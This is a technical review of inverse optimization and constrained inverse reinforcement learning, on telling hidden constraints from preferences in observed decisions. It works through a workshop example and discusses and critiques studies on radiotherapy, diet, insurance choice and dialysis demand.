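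The example again uses the decision (−2, 6) and the triangle with corners at (−6, −6), (8, −6) and (−6, 22). The first coefficient of the first row, the second of the second row and both of the third row are uncertain, with prior values for α of 0.5, 0.5 and (1, 0). Making the first, second or third constraint bind would require increasing its α by a total of 1.5, 1.5 or 1, respectively. The third needs the smallest increase, so its α becomes (1, 1) and the constraint becomes −2x₁ − x₂ − |x₁| − |x₂| ≥ −10, which holds with equality at (−2, 6). The implied cost vector is (−1, −2).

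An observer who started from the same triangle but assumed the nominal coefficients were wrong would have moved the first constraint and inferred costs of (1.2, −0.6). The two explanations differ on whether the decision maker was trying to raise or lower the first variable, and the decision alone isn't enough to tell which is right. The inferred margin therefore depends on assuming that the nominal coefficients are correct and that the decision maker optimized against the worst case.

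Planning for every coefficient to be at its worst at once can be very cautious, so Chan and Kaw also consider uncertainty sets with a budget Γᵢ, which limits how many coefficients in constraint i can deviate fully at the same time. Here the ranges are known and the task is to recover the budgets. Suppose the third constraint has α = (2, 1). Its nominal surplus at (−2, 6) is 8. A full deviation of the second coefficient uses up 6 of this, and half a deviation of the first uses up the other 2, so the constraint binds at a budget of 1.5, which is 0.5 above its prior budget of 1. The first constraint would need an increase of 0.6. The second can't bind at any budget, because full deviations of all its coefficients would use up only 3 of its surplus of 12. If no constraint could bind, there would be no exact solution.

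### Application to radiation therapy

In radiation therapy, planners are unsure of the patient's exact position and the depth at which a beam delivers its peak dose. Clinics increasingly use databases of past plans to design new ones, and researchers have used inverse optimization to recover the objective weights behind those plans. Chan and Kaw point out that commercial software can now optimize plans robustly. To learn from such plans, researchers will need to recover the planner's uncertainty set as well as the weights.

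*Robustness assessment of radiotherapy treatment plans in Switzerland*, a survey of 11 institutions, supports the premise that real plans include margins. All 11 added margins from the literature around the target volume, and 6 allowed changes to those margins when optimizing a plan. At those 6, a planner may have used a different margin from the published one, so an observer may need to infer it. However, these margins enlarge the volume to be treated, so an observer would have to translate them into ranges for coefficients before using this method.

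Chan and Kaw illustrated the models only with two-variable examples and did not apply them to treatment plans. The models also require the observer to see the whole decision, whereas *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes an inverse problem in which the observer sees only some of the decision's components.

### Is the implied cost vector plausible?

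All of these models set the cost vector perpendicular to one constraint. For the workshop, this gives the wrong profits even if the prior coefficients are right. Both the first machine limit and the labour limit bind at (3, 1), so no coefficients have to change, and the method can return profits of (1, 0) or (1, 1). The true profits of (3, 2) combine the coefficients of both constraints. The region is still correct, and Chan and Kaw include the cost vector only to ensure the decision is optimal for some goal.

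The problem is more serious when only one constraint binds. The stationarity condition then requires the cost vector to be a multiple of that constraint's row, so an observer who rejects the implied costs must also reject the region. In a treatment plan, the implied costs can represent goals that no planner wants. If the only binding constraint is an upper limit on the dose to a healthy organ, the implied goal is to give that organ as much radiation as possible. If it is a minimum dose to the tumour, the implied goal is to give the tumour as little as possible.

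Chan and Kaw concede that their models may imply a cost vector that is unreasonable for the application. They suggest adding side conditions on the costs, but don't know whether the problem would remain tractable. The argument that reduces the first model to m separate programs depends on being able to put all the weight on one constraint, and a condition on the costs could prevent that.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh object to leaving the costs unknown, because almost any decision is optimal for some objective once the region can change, and the observer can't judge how good the decision was. They assume a known cost vector and require each row to have length 1, which rules out zero rows without restricting the right-hand sides. If x̂ is optimal, every feasible decision must satisfy c·x ≥ c·x̂, so they can use this inequality as one of the constraints. The other constraints need only allow x̂.

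For the workshop, the inequality is the bound on profit, 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11. It isn't one of the workshop's limits, and on its own it would allow 5 units of the second good, which the workshop can't make. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh warn that if a model is fitted to one decision, every constraint may even pass through that point, leaving no other point feasible, so they use several observations.

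## Why costs and constraints are hard to tell apart

Suppose a driver always drives at 100 kilometres an hour on a certain road. She may prefer that speed, or she may prefer 120 and be obeying a speed limit of 100. Watching her on that road for a year won't show which explanation is right.

The two explanations are closer than they look. Say she minimizes (x − 120)², the squared distance between her speed x and the speed she likes, subject to x ≤ 100. The stationarity condition at x = 100 is 2(100 − 120) + λ = 0, so the shadow price of the limit is 40. Now remove the limit and charge her 40 for each kilometre an hour above 100, with a refund of 40 for each one below. Her cost becomes

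(x − 120)² + 40(x − 100) = (x − 100)² + 400.

Apart from the constant 400, this is the cost of a driver who simply likes 100.

### Turning a constraint into a penalty

The same thing happens in any convex problem that satisfies the KKT conditions. Let x̂ minimize f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each i, with shadow prices λᵢ, and define

L(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(x).

L is convex because the shadow prices are nonnegative, and stationarity means that its gradient is zero at x̂. A convex function reaches its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so x̂ minimizes L without constraints. An observer who sees only x̂ can explain it by the original costs and constraints, or by L alone. The observer could also turn some constraints into penalties and keep the rest.

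L can have other minimizers too. If f₀ is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, then so is L, and x̂ is its only minimizer. The driver's cost is of this kind, so both explanations predict exactly 100. In a linear program nothing curves. With shadow prices of 1, 0 and 2, the workshop's profit minus the penalties is

3x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₁ − 3) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 4) = 11.

Every plan now earns 11, so the observed plan is optimal, but so is every other plan, and the penalized model can't predict which one the workshop will choose. Turning only the labour limit into a penalty works a little better. The first good then earns 1 and the second earns 0. Within the machine limits, (3, 1) is optimal, but so is (3, 3), which the real workshop can't make.

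### Two accounts of the workshop

A penalty that rises with use can single out one plan. Suppose the observer knows both machine limits but not why the workshop uses exactly 4 units of labour. It may have 4 units and no more. Or it may be able to hire as much labour as it likes at a rising cost, so that q units cost q²/4 on top of ordinary wages. In the second case the workshop maximizes

3x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)²/4 subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3.

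At 4 units, the marginal cost of labour is 2 per unit, which equals the shadow price of the labour limit in the first account. The only best plan is again (3, 1). The table compares the two accounts as conditions change.

| Conditions | Fixed labour limit | Rising labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of 3 and 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Profits of 2 and 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Profits of 3 and 2, first machine limit falls to 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
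| Profits of 4 and 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Profits of 2 and 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Profits of 3 and 2, any labour limit abolished | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |

Swapping the profits was enough to determine all three limits when the observer knew the costs. Here the swap can't distinguish a limit on labour from a penalty for using it, because the shadow price of labour is 2 both before and after. Lowering the first machine limit doesn't distinguish them either, for the same reason. The two explanations predict different decisions at profits of 4 and 3, where the shadow price would be 3, and at profits of 2 and 1, where it would be 1. A penalty can replace a constraint only while it matches the shadow price, so even a long and varied record may fail to distinguish them if that price hardly moved.

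### What a linear program leaves open

Even if we assume that the objective and constraints are linear, observed decisions do not determine the scale or order of the constraints, any redundant constraints, or the exact values of slack limits.

The costs are also undetermined, even for an observer who knows the region. By stationarity, the cost vector can be any nonnegative combination of the binding rows. At (3, 1), the profits can be any values with c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ 0, such as 3 and 2 or 100 and 1.

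When the region is unknown too, the data are consistent with every pair of a nonzero cost vector c and a region X such that

x̂ ∈ X and c·x ≤ c·x̂ for every x in X.

Observing one optimal decision x̂ excludes no nonzero cost vector, and it excludes a convex region only if x̂ lies outside the region or in its interior. For any nonzero c, x̂ is optimal over the half-space of plans with c·x ≤ c·x̂. Conversely, for any convex region with x̂ on its boundary, some nonzero cost vector makes x̂ optimal. Chan and Kaw rely on this fact when they note that exact optimality is always achievable if nothing restricts the constraint coefficients.

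### What further data can separate them

The simplest remedy is to know the costs. Knowing that the workshop cares only about profits of 3 and 2 rules out a rising labour cost. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh defend the assumption that costs are known with examples in which the goal is fairly clear, such as a dieter who wants to cut calories or sodium. But the observer has to know all the costs. If the dieter also dislikes fish and the model omits this, the method will treat the dislike as a constraint. That may suit a menu planner, since the dieter won't eat the fish either way. The mistake is worse for someone who wants to know what the dieter would eat if fish were free. In robotics, some methods that learn from trajectories allow for uncertain costs.

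An observer who doesn't know the costs may still see them shift by a known amount, and the response can help distinguish a limit from a cost. When both goods sell for 1 more, a workshop with a labour limit stays at (3, 1), while one with a rising labour cost moves to (3, 3). This test requires a shift that comes from outside and doesn't change the limits. If a boom raised prices and also brought more workers to town, a move to (3, 3) could just as well reflect a looser limit. Staying at (3, 1) doesn't prove there is a limit either. If every unit of labour beyond the fourth cost an extra 5, the workshop would stay there until the second good earned more than 5. A finite change in prices can't distinguish a limit from a steep enough penalty, although the workshop's choices are the same either way for prices within the range tested.

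Decisions made with different goals in the same region also provide evidence. If fifty drivers, some in a hurry and some not, all drive at exactly 100, a speed limit is a more plausible explanation than fifty identical preferences. Or suppose an observer knows none of the workshop's profits, but sees it make (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) on different days. The plan (2, 2) lies halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3), so a linear objective can make it optimal only if all three plans are equally profitable. The two goods must therefore have earned the same profit per unit on the day the workshop made (2, 2). The goods can't both have made a loss, or (1, 1) would have been better. So the workshop wanted to make as many units as possible, and no feasible plan has more than 4.

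That argument recovers the labour limit without any prices, but it works only if the objective is linear, the choices are exactly optimal and the region stayed the same on all four days. It depends heavily on the linear objective. With a rising labour cost of q²/4, the workshop could have chosen each of the four plans at suitable profits without any labour limit.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the idea to demonstrations from experts who share hard constraints but have different preferences, when the demonstrations are not labeled by expert. Its algorithm alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each demonstration and updating the preferences and constraints. It looks for forbidden states only among those that no expert visited. This works best if the experts' preferences are varied enough that at least one of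 them would have visited each permitted state, since a permitted state that all the experts dislike looks much like a forbidden one.

A more direct way to tell them apart is to change the limit while preferences stay fixed. If the speed limit rises from 100 to 110, a driver who speeds up to 110 was held back by the old limit, while one who stays at 100 was not. Lowering the limit to 80 wouldn't distinguish these drivers, because both would slow down to 80 if they obey the law. The observer also has to assume that the new limit didn't change the driver's preferences, and a higher limit might persuade her that the road is safe at 110.

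Seeing her on a road with no limit is more informative, because it shows the speed she likes. If she drives at 120 there and has the same tastes on both roads, a limit must have held her to 100 on the first. Lifting one constraint is less informative when others remain. Without its labour limit, the workshop moves to (3, 3) and stops at the machine limits. This shows that the labour limit had kept it from making more of the second good, but not how much that good was worth.

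### Constrained inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward, the quantity it tries to maximize, from its behaviour over many steps. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action in each state and a transition law gives the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds safety costs whose expected discounted total must stay below a threshold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer knows these safety costs and thresholds and must infer only the reward. Their results therefore show how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the constraints are known.

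The occupancy measure μ describes an agent's behaviour as the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The agent solves a convex problem, maximizing r·μ − f(μ) subject to the transition law and the safety constraints, where r is the reward and f is a regularization term that typically favours more random behaviour. If f is strictly convex and Slater's condition holds, the agent behaves exactly like one without safety constraints whose reward is r minus the safety costs, each multiplied by its shadow price. Without strict convexity, as in a linear program, the constrained agent's optimal behaviour is only one of possibly several that are optimal for the unconstrained agent.

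In a two-action example, the second action is worth 2 more than the first, f is the negative Shannon entropy, and a safety constraint allows the second action at most 75 percent of the time. Without the constraint, the agent would choose the second action 88 percent of the time, so the constraint binds and the agent chooses it 75 percent of the time. An observer who ignores the constraint concludes that the second action is worth about 1.1 more than the first, but one who knows about the constraint can conclude only that it is worth at least that much more, since any larger advantage would lead to the same 75 percent.

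Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterize every reward that explains the behaviour. Starting from a gradient of f (or a subgradient, if f has kinks), one can add three kinds of term:

- Potential shaping assigns a number η(s) to each state and adds η(s) minus the discounted expected value of η at the next state. Along any trajectory these additions cancel except for a part that depends on the starting state, so they never change which behaviour is best.
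- Any nonnegative multiple of a binding safety cost can be added, as in the two-action example.
- The reward for any action that the agent never takes can be lowered by any amount.

The last kind disappears if the gradient of f grows without bound as the probability of any action approaches zero, because the agent then tries every action occasionally. Shannon entropy and relative entropy have this property, unlike squared-norm regularization, sparse Tsallis entropy or no regularization. Earlier work had shown that the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping under entropy regularization, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this result fails when a safety constraint is binding.

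A recovered reward transfers if it leads to the right behaviour under new conditions. For regularizations that are strictly convex and have the unbounded gradient, every reward that fits the data transfers to all nearby transition laws and all safety thresholds if and only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. The data never determine it this closely when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted. One remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If no combination of those features can reproduce potential shaping or a safety cost, the data determine the reward exactly. The observer can check this condition by comparing the ranks of some matrices, but must know the transition law and the constraints.

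Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, two of which carried a reward of 0.5. Safety constraints limited the time spent in two rectangles. They gave each method the expert's exact occupancy measure and allowed it a separate reward for each cell. The method that ignored the constraints learned a reward that lost only 0.01 in performance under the original limits, but 0.59 once the limits were lifted. That reward had included the constraints as a penalty, which was wrong once the limits changed. The method that accounted for the constraints lost 0.0017 after the limits were lifted, and almost nothing when it could place rewards only on the 20 boundary cells, a restriction that met the rank condition. This is one small simulation, but its results match the theory closely.

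In practice, observers see demonstrations, not the exact occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the safety constraints and study what happens when the recovered reward makes the expert only nearly optimal. Earlier results guaranteed transfer from two experts with the same reward and different transition laws, if the laws satisfied a rank condition. In a two-state counterexample the condition holds, yet the negative of the true reward makes one expert optimal and the other nearly optimal. Actions hardly affect the next state in either environment, so the experts' behaviour reveals little about which state they prefer. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, optimizing the wrong reward leads to very poor behaviour.

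Their replacement for the rank condition measures how different two transition laws are by the angles between the corresponding subspaces of potential shaping terms. If the experts' recovered suboptimality is at most ε̂, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where θ₂ is the second-smallest of these angles, and η and σ are constants that depend on the regularization and the problem. A single expert guarantees transfer only to similar environments. The bounds need the same steep kind of regularization, and the constants can be so unfavourable that a useful guarantee requires a tiny ε̂. In a grid with wind, rewards learned from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind transferred better as the wind grew stronger and the two environments became more different. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds sets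 of environments with chosen angles between them and uses them in its experiments.

These later guarantees hold when the transition law changes, and the 2023 results also hold when known safety thresholds change. None of them shows how to recover an unknown reward and unknown constraints together.

### Unobserved options in economics

Economists face the same problem when they don't know which options a consumer considered. A household that stays with an expensive insurance plan may like it, or may never have looked at the others. The set of options considered corresponds to the feasible region, and it can be small because of inattention, search costs or actual restrictions on what the consumer may choose.

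Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, find evidence of this hidden set in how demand responds to prices. If everyone considers every plan, a small rise in the price of plan A moves people who were almost indifferent between A and B to B, and the same rise in the price of B moves an equal number to A, so the two responses are symmetric. If some consumers instead keep their default plan and consider others only when its price rises, the responses are asymmetric. A higher default price also makes more people consider other plans, whereas those who are not considering other plans don't notice a change in a rival's price.

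The difference can be turned into a measure of attention. Let m be the share of consumers who are awake, which depends on the default's price p₀, and let s₀ and sⱼ be the market shares of the default and of rival j. Only consumers who are awake buy rival plans and their responses are symmetric, so

∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ = sⱼ · m′/m.

For example, suppose a rival has 20 percent of the market. Raising the default's price by 1 adds 0.5 percentage points to the rival's share, while raising the rival's price by 1 adds 0.1 points to the default's share. Dividing the difference of 0.4 points by the rival's 20 percent share shows that the share of people who are awake grew by 2 percent of its previous size. To find that share itself, the observer needs a reference point, such as a price so high that everyone wakes up.

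Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove identification for this model, for a second model in which consumers notice each product independently with a probability that depends on its own characteristics, and for hybrids of the two. They need no data on which products consumers considered, and they let prices affect both attention and preferences. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment in which participants chose from known subsets of 10 goods. Using only the choices, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and the preferences one would estimate from the true subsets. This is stronger evidence than good forecasts would be, because the estimates could be checked against the true subsets.

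Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug programme, where more than 90 percent of beneficiaries keep their plan each year. If beneficiaries stay because switching is costly, moving them to a cheaper plan by default is pointless, since they will move back. But when the researchers allow for inattention, they estimate that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

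The result depends on the assumed form of inattention. Barseghyan and colleagues (2021), whose work Abaluck and Adams-Prassl discuss, do not restrict how consideration sets form, and they let this process depend on the same unobserved factors as preferences. This allows for many more kinds of limited attention, but the data then narrow the answer only to a set of possibilities, which economists call partial identification.

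Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, use a model with fewer restrictions, which requires richer data. Suppose 30 percent of the patients in an area use a certain clinic. It could be that half of the patients wanted it and the clinic accepted 60 percent of those, or that 60 percent wanted it and the clinic accepted half. To distinguish these cases, the observer needs one variable that affects only what patients want and another that affects only which clinics will take them. Agarwal and Somaini prove that the two variables together determine the joint distribution of preferences and choice sets, and that in their general model neither is enough alone. Stronger assumptions about how choice sets form, such as those of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, can replace a missing variable.

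Agarwal and Somaini apply their method to kidney dialysis in California. Patients travel to dialysis several times a week, so distance affects which facility they want, and Agarwal and Somaini assume that it doesn't affect admission. For admissions, they use a facility's caseload relative to its normal level, assuming that patients don't care about short-term changes in it. Facilities admitted fewer new patients when they were unusually busy, and patients travelled further when nearby facilities were unusually busy. They estimate that a patient's first-choice facility accepts them only 59.1 percent of the time. In a model that ignored this, the largest facilities would also appear to be the most desirable.

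As a shortcut, Agarwal and Somaini also assumed patients could choose any facility but included each facility's caseload in their preferences. This treats a constraint as a penalty, and it gave biased estimates of where patients would go if they left their current facility.

### When only prediction matters

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour in unchanged conditions may not need to tell costs from constraints, since explanations that always lead to the same decision predict equally well. There is good theoretical support for this view. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner that matches the expert's expected discounted total of each feature gets the same expected reward as the expert, without finding the weights. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship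 learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, describe a similar guarantee. The learner picks the policy that does best relative to the expert under the least favourable cost in some class. If the true cost is in that class, the learner's policy is at most a known amount worse than the expert's. When the costs themselves are of interest, Junca and Leiva add a prior belief about them, because many different costs fit the observed behaviour.

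The amount of data needed is also finite and known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that when rewards are bounded combinations of d features, (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ) sufficiently long trajectories bring a learner within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest feature value. With 36 features no larger than 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 23,000 trajectories. The guarantee holds whether or not the data determine the reward, but it assumes that the learner knows the constraints and faces the same ones as the expert.

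The reply has limits even on its own terms. In a linear program, the penalized model may give every plan the same value and so fail to predict the observed decision. A learner that performs well on average may also be unsafe, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee that the learner satisfies the expert's constraints. Finally, keeping conditions unchanged means keeping the profits fixed as well as the setting. The workshop's machines and labour supply were the same at profits of 3 and 2 as at 4 and 3, but the two accounts of it gave different predictions.

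Retail data suggest that the distinction can matter for ordinary forecasting too. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2023), in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets*, compared standard choice models with models in which customers first narrow the options to a consideration set and then choose from it. The two-stage models forecast long-term and warehouse-level sales better, and did significantly better on online platforms, where customers usually consider only a small part of the listings. The long-term advantage probably arises because products and prices change more over longer periods. However, better forecasts alone don't show that the inferred consideration sets were the real ones.

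## Fitting a region to accepted and rejected decisions

Records of past decisions usually include many that were possible but few that were best. Suppose the workshop's books list the plans (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), all made when the two goods earned 3 and 2 per unit, so that the plans earned 5, 9, 10 and 11. The first three earned less than the fourth, perhaps because orders were slow or the manager was away, so they show what the workshop could do but not what was best.

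In Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's method, the observer knows the cost vector and assumes that every recorded decision was feasible and that the best of them, x⁰, was optimal. The method then searches for linear constraints that allow all the recorded decisions and make x⁰ optimal.

### The model and its reformulation

The forward problem is to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and Gx ≥ h, where the observer knows G and h but not A and b. Writing xᵏ for the recorded decisions, the inverse problem is:

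minimize F(A, b)
subject to
aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ for every unknown constraint i and every decision k,
c·x⁰ = b·y + h·w,
Aᵀy + Gᵀw = c,
‖aᵢ‖ = 1 for every i.

The loss function F picks one region out of the many that fit. The vectors y and w are the shadow prices of the unknown and known constraints, respectively. They must be nonnegative for the two equations to prove that x⁰ is optimal, although the model as printed omits this condition. Both equations are bilinear because they multiply unknown shadow prices by unknown limits or coefficients.

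Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh remove these products by working out how small and how large the region can be. Any region that fits must contain the convex hull of the recorded decisions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. It must also lie inside the half-space c·x ≥ c·x⁰, which for the workshop is the bound on profit, 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11. The hull is a triangle of area 2, and the half-space leaves a triangle of area about 10 once the observer rules out negative quantities. The workshop's true region has an area of 7 and lies between the two.

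Since the half-space doesn't exclude any region that fits, the observer can add it to the known constraints. If it is given a shadow price of 1 and every other constraint a shadow price of 0, the two equations become c·x⁰ = c·x⁰ and c = c, which hold for any A and b. The observer can therefore drop both equations and all the shadow prices, and only needs to find rows of length 1 that allow every recorded decision.

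In an example with five decisions, the original and reformulated models gave the same answers. With 19 decisions and six unknown constraints, a nonlinear solver couldn't find the best solution to most versions of the original model, so Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh solved only the reformulated one.

The rule that each row must have length 1 is still nonconvex. In their computations, they replaced it with a rule that the coefficients in each row add up to 1 or −1, which needs only one either-or choice per row. The new rule excludes any constraint whose coefficients add up to zero, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, a limitation they don't discuss. A dieter who always eats at least as many servings of vegetables as of meat is following a constraint of this form.

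### Choosing among the regions that fit

With a loss of zero, any region that fits will do, and the solver may simply return the half-space again for every unknown constraint. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh propose four more informative losses:

- Adherence measures the distance from a prior estimate of the constraints. If the prior region already allows every recorded decision, the method returns it unchanged, however large it is.
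- Adjacency adds up the distances from every decision to every constraint. Each constraint then poses the same problem, so the solution tends to repeat the side closest to the centre of the data. In the example with 19 decisions, all six constraints came out as the same line and the region was unbounded.
- Fairness takes each decision's total distance to all the constraints and tries to make these totals equal. The printed formula adds up signed differences from the average, which always come to zero, so the intended loss presumably uses their sizes.
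- Compactness adds up the distance from each decision to its nearest constraint. It needs binary variables to select which constraint is nearest.

They also suggest minimizing one loss and then using a second to choose among the solutions that tie. Fairness in particular needs a second loss. If distance is measured by slack, aᵢ·xᵏ − bᵢ, Fairness restricts the directions in which the sides face but not how far out they lie, because moving a side outwards adds the same amount to every decision's total and leaves the differences between the totals unchanged. In the example with five decisions, Fairness followed by Adjacency gave exactly the convex hull.

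The choice of loss function matters most when costs change. The table compares the workshop's true region with three regions that fit its four recorded plans. The second row shows the result of Adjacency, which finds the labour limit because three of the four plans lie on it. In the last column, the second good sells for less than it costs to make.

| Region (with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0) | Best plan at profits of 3 and 2 | At 2 and 3 | At 3 and −1 |
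|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space only | Any plan earning 11 | (0, 5.5) | (3⅔, 0) |
| Half-space and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | Any plan from (3, 1) to (3⅔, 0) | (0, 4) | (3⅔, 0) |
| Convex hull of the records | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| True region | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |

The two larger regions lead to plans the workshop can't carry out. The hull never leads to such plans, but it contains only mixtures of past plans, so it misses (3, 0). It gets the middle column right because (1, 3) happens to be one of the past plans.

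Ebrahimkhani (2023), in *A Tractable Approach To Inverse Optimization Under Euclidean Norm*, notes that it is unclear which of the possible regions fits the data best, and proposes measuring fit using the distances from the decisions to the boundary. This gives the observer a consistent way to choose a region, but the observer still cannot tell from the recorded plans alone whether the workshop could also have made (3, 0).

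### Optimality by construction

The added half-space makes x⁰ optimal whatever the other constraints are. This step is mathematically sound because every region that makes x⁰ optimal lies inside the half-space anyway. In practice, however, the optimality of x⁰ no longer helps to correct the individual limits.

Without the half-space, the engineer's guessed limits of 4, 4 and 5 had to change to 3, 4 and 4 to make (3, 1) optimal. Adherence would keep the original limits when the half-space is included, because all four recorded plans satisfy them. Only the half-space would then exclude (3, 2).

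If (3, 1) was the best plan at profits of 3 and 2, the half-space remains valid at any other profits, because it describes what the workshop can make. It becomes invalid when a limit changes. With a fifth unit of labour, the workshop could make (3, 2), but the half-space would still exclude it. An observer updating the model would have no correct labour limit to adjust.

The half-space is also wrong from the start if the best recorded decision was not optimal. If the books had not included (3, 1), the best record would be (2, 2), and the half-space 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10 would exclude a plan the workshop can make. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh acknowledge this overfitting. They suggest drawing an uncertainty set around x⁰ and using the best point in that set instead, which moves the half-space outwards.

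### A diet study

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh applied the method to 100 daily records of food intake, covering 26 foods, from a dataset based on an American nutrition survey. Eight nutritional constraints were known, such as a minimum for fibre and a maximum for cholesterol. They aimed to infer 30 more to represent the dieter's unstated preferences, using Fairness and then Compactness as the losses. They did this once for a dieter maximizing protein and once for a dieter minimizing sodium.

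With only the eight nutritional constraints, the high-protein diet included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage a day, and the low-sodium diet consisted of three foods, mostly fruit. The inferred constraints led to more varied diets with smaller portions. The average distance from the recorded diets, measured as the sum of the differences in servings across all foods, fell from 30.5 to 15.2 for the high-protein diet and from 19.0 to 14.5 for the low-sodium diet.

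These diets are clearly more like what people eat, but this is weak evidence that the method found real preferences. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh measured closeness to the same 100 days they had used to fit the region, and a region fitted tightly around past diets will produce similar ones. Nobody rated the new diets. The half-space also caps protein at the level of the best recorded day, and the comparison diet had no such cap, so some of the improvement may come from the half-space rather than the 30 inferred constraints. The cap also prevents the model from recommending more protein than the dieter has already managed, which limits its use for planning.

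### Using rejected decisions

A rejected decision can rule out regions that are consistent with the accepted decisions. If the workshop's manager refuses (0, 4), the refusal rules out the first two regions in the table above, because both allow that plan. Refusing (3, 2) would add no information at the original profits, because the half-space already excludes it.

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, a paper also titled *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference*, use both kinds of decision. An accepted decision must satisfy every constraint, which is easy to write down. A rejected one need only violate one of them, and the observer doesn't know which. For each rejected decision xᵏ and each of the m constraints, the model therefore has a variable yᵢₖ that is 0 or 1:

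aᵢ·xᵏ ≤ bᵢ − ε + M yᵢₖ for every i
Σᵢ yᵢₖ ≤ m − 1

Here ε is a small positive number and M a large one. If yᵢₖ is 0, the decision must violate constraint i by at least ε. If yᵢₖ is 1, the condition has no effect because M is large. The second line requires at least one of the m variables to be 0, so the decision violates at least one constraint.

A convex region can fit the data only if no rejected decision lies in the convex hull of the accepted ones. If the manager accepted (1, 3) and (3, 1) but rejected (2, 2), the observer would have to discard one of the answers or give up convexity. Without such a conflict, one constraint for each rejected decision, plus one to make x⁰ optimal, is always enough.

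The loss in their application, called separation distance, measures how far each rejected decision is from the furthest constraint that excludes it. Making this distance as large as possible pushes the boundary up against the accepted decisions. For the workshop, with ordinary distance and (0, 4) as the only rejected decision, the fitted constraint is x₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. But (0, 4) was rejected because of the second machine limit, x₂ ≤ 3, and the fitted constraint would also forbid (0, 3), which the workshop can make.

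The coefficients of this constraint also add up to zero, and the study normalizes rows in the same way as the earlier study, so the solver can only approach the constraint by using larger and larger coefficients. The study measures distance by slack, which grows with the coefficients, so the objective would keep rising until it reached the limit set by M. The answer can therefore depend on M, which is an arbitrary constant.

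Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi also allow curved objectives and constraints, if the observer knows the form of each constraint and only its parameters are missing. The half-space needs some care here. Suppose the decision maker minimizes x₁² + x₂² and the best accepted decision is (1, 1), with a cost of 2. Excluding everything that costs less than 2 is not enough. The point (1.5, 0) costs 2.25, but a convex region that contained both it and (1, 1) would also contain (1.2, 0.6), which costs only 1.8. They therefore use the half-space whose edge is tangent to the cost curve at the best decision,

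∇f(x⁰)·(x − x⁰) ≥ 0,

which in this example is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. A decision x⁰ minimizes a convex cost over a convex region exactly when every point of the region satisfies this inequality. As in the linear case, adding it makes the KKT conditions unnecessary. With a curved cost, the best decision may lie between the accepted ones, so x⁰ is the cheapest point in their convex hull.

### The breast-cancer study

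In radiation therapy, an oncologist accepts or rejects each plan and may depart from the clinical guidelines. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tried to learn oncologists' unstated criteria from 105 breast-cancer plans. Only five were real, four accepted and one rejected. To create the other 100, they copied each real plan 20 times, changed the doses at random by up to 20 percent, and gave every copy the label of its original. They then inferred 10 linear constraints on 14 dose measurements from a random 60 percent of the plans and tested the constraints on the rest.

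On average, 98.4 percent of the held-out plans inside the learned region were labeled "accepted", and 94.2 percent of the accepted plans lay inside it. No accepted plan met all eight clinical guidelines, which Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi take as a sign that the guidelines are too strict.

The results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for new patients, because altered copies of the same five plans appear in both the training and the test data. A method that had only learned to recognize four of the plans would score well. All the rejected plans derive from one patient's plan, and since 80 percent of the plans are accepted, a rule that accepted everything would be right 80 percent of the time. A fairer test would hold out every copy of one patient's plan, but holding out the patient whose plans were rejected would leave no rejected plans to learn from, so this dataset can't show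 whether the method would recognize an unacceptable plan for a new patient.

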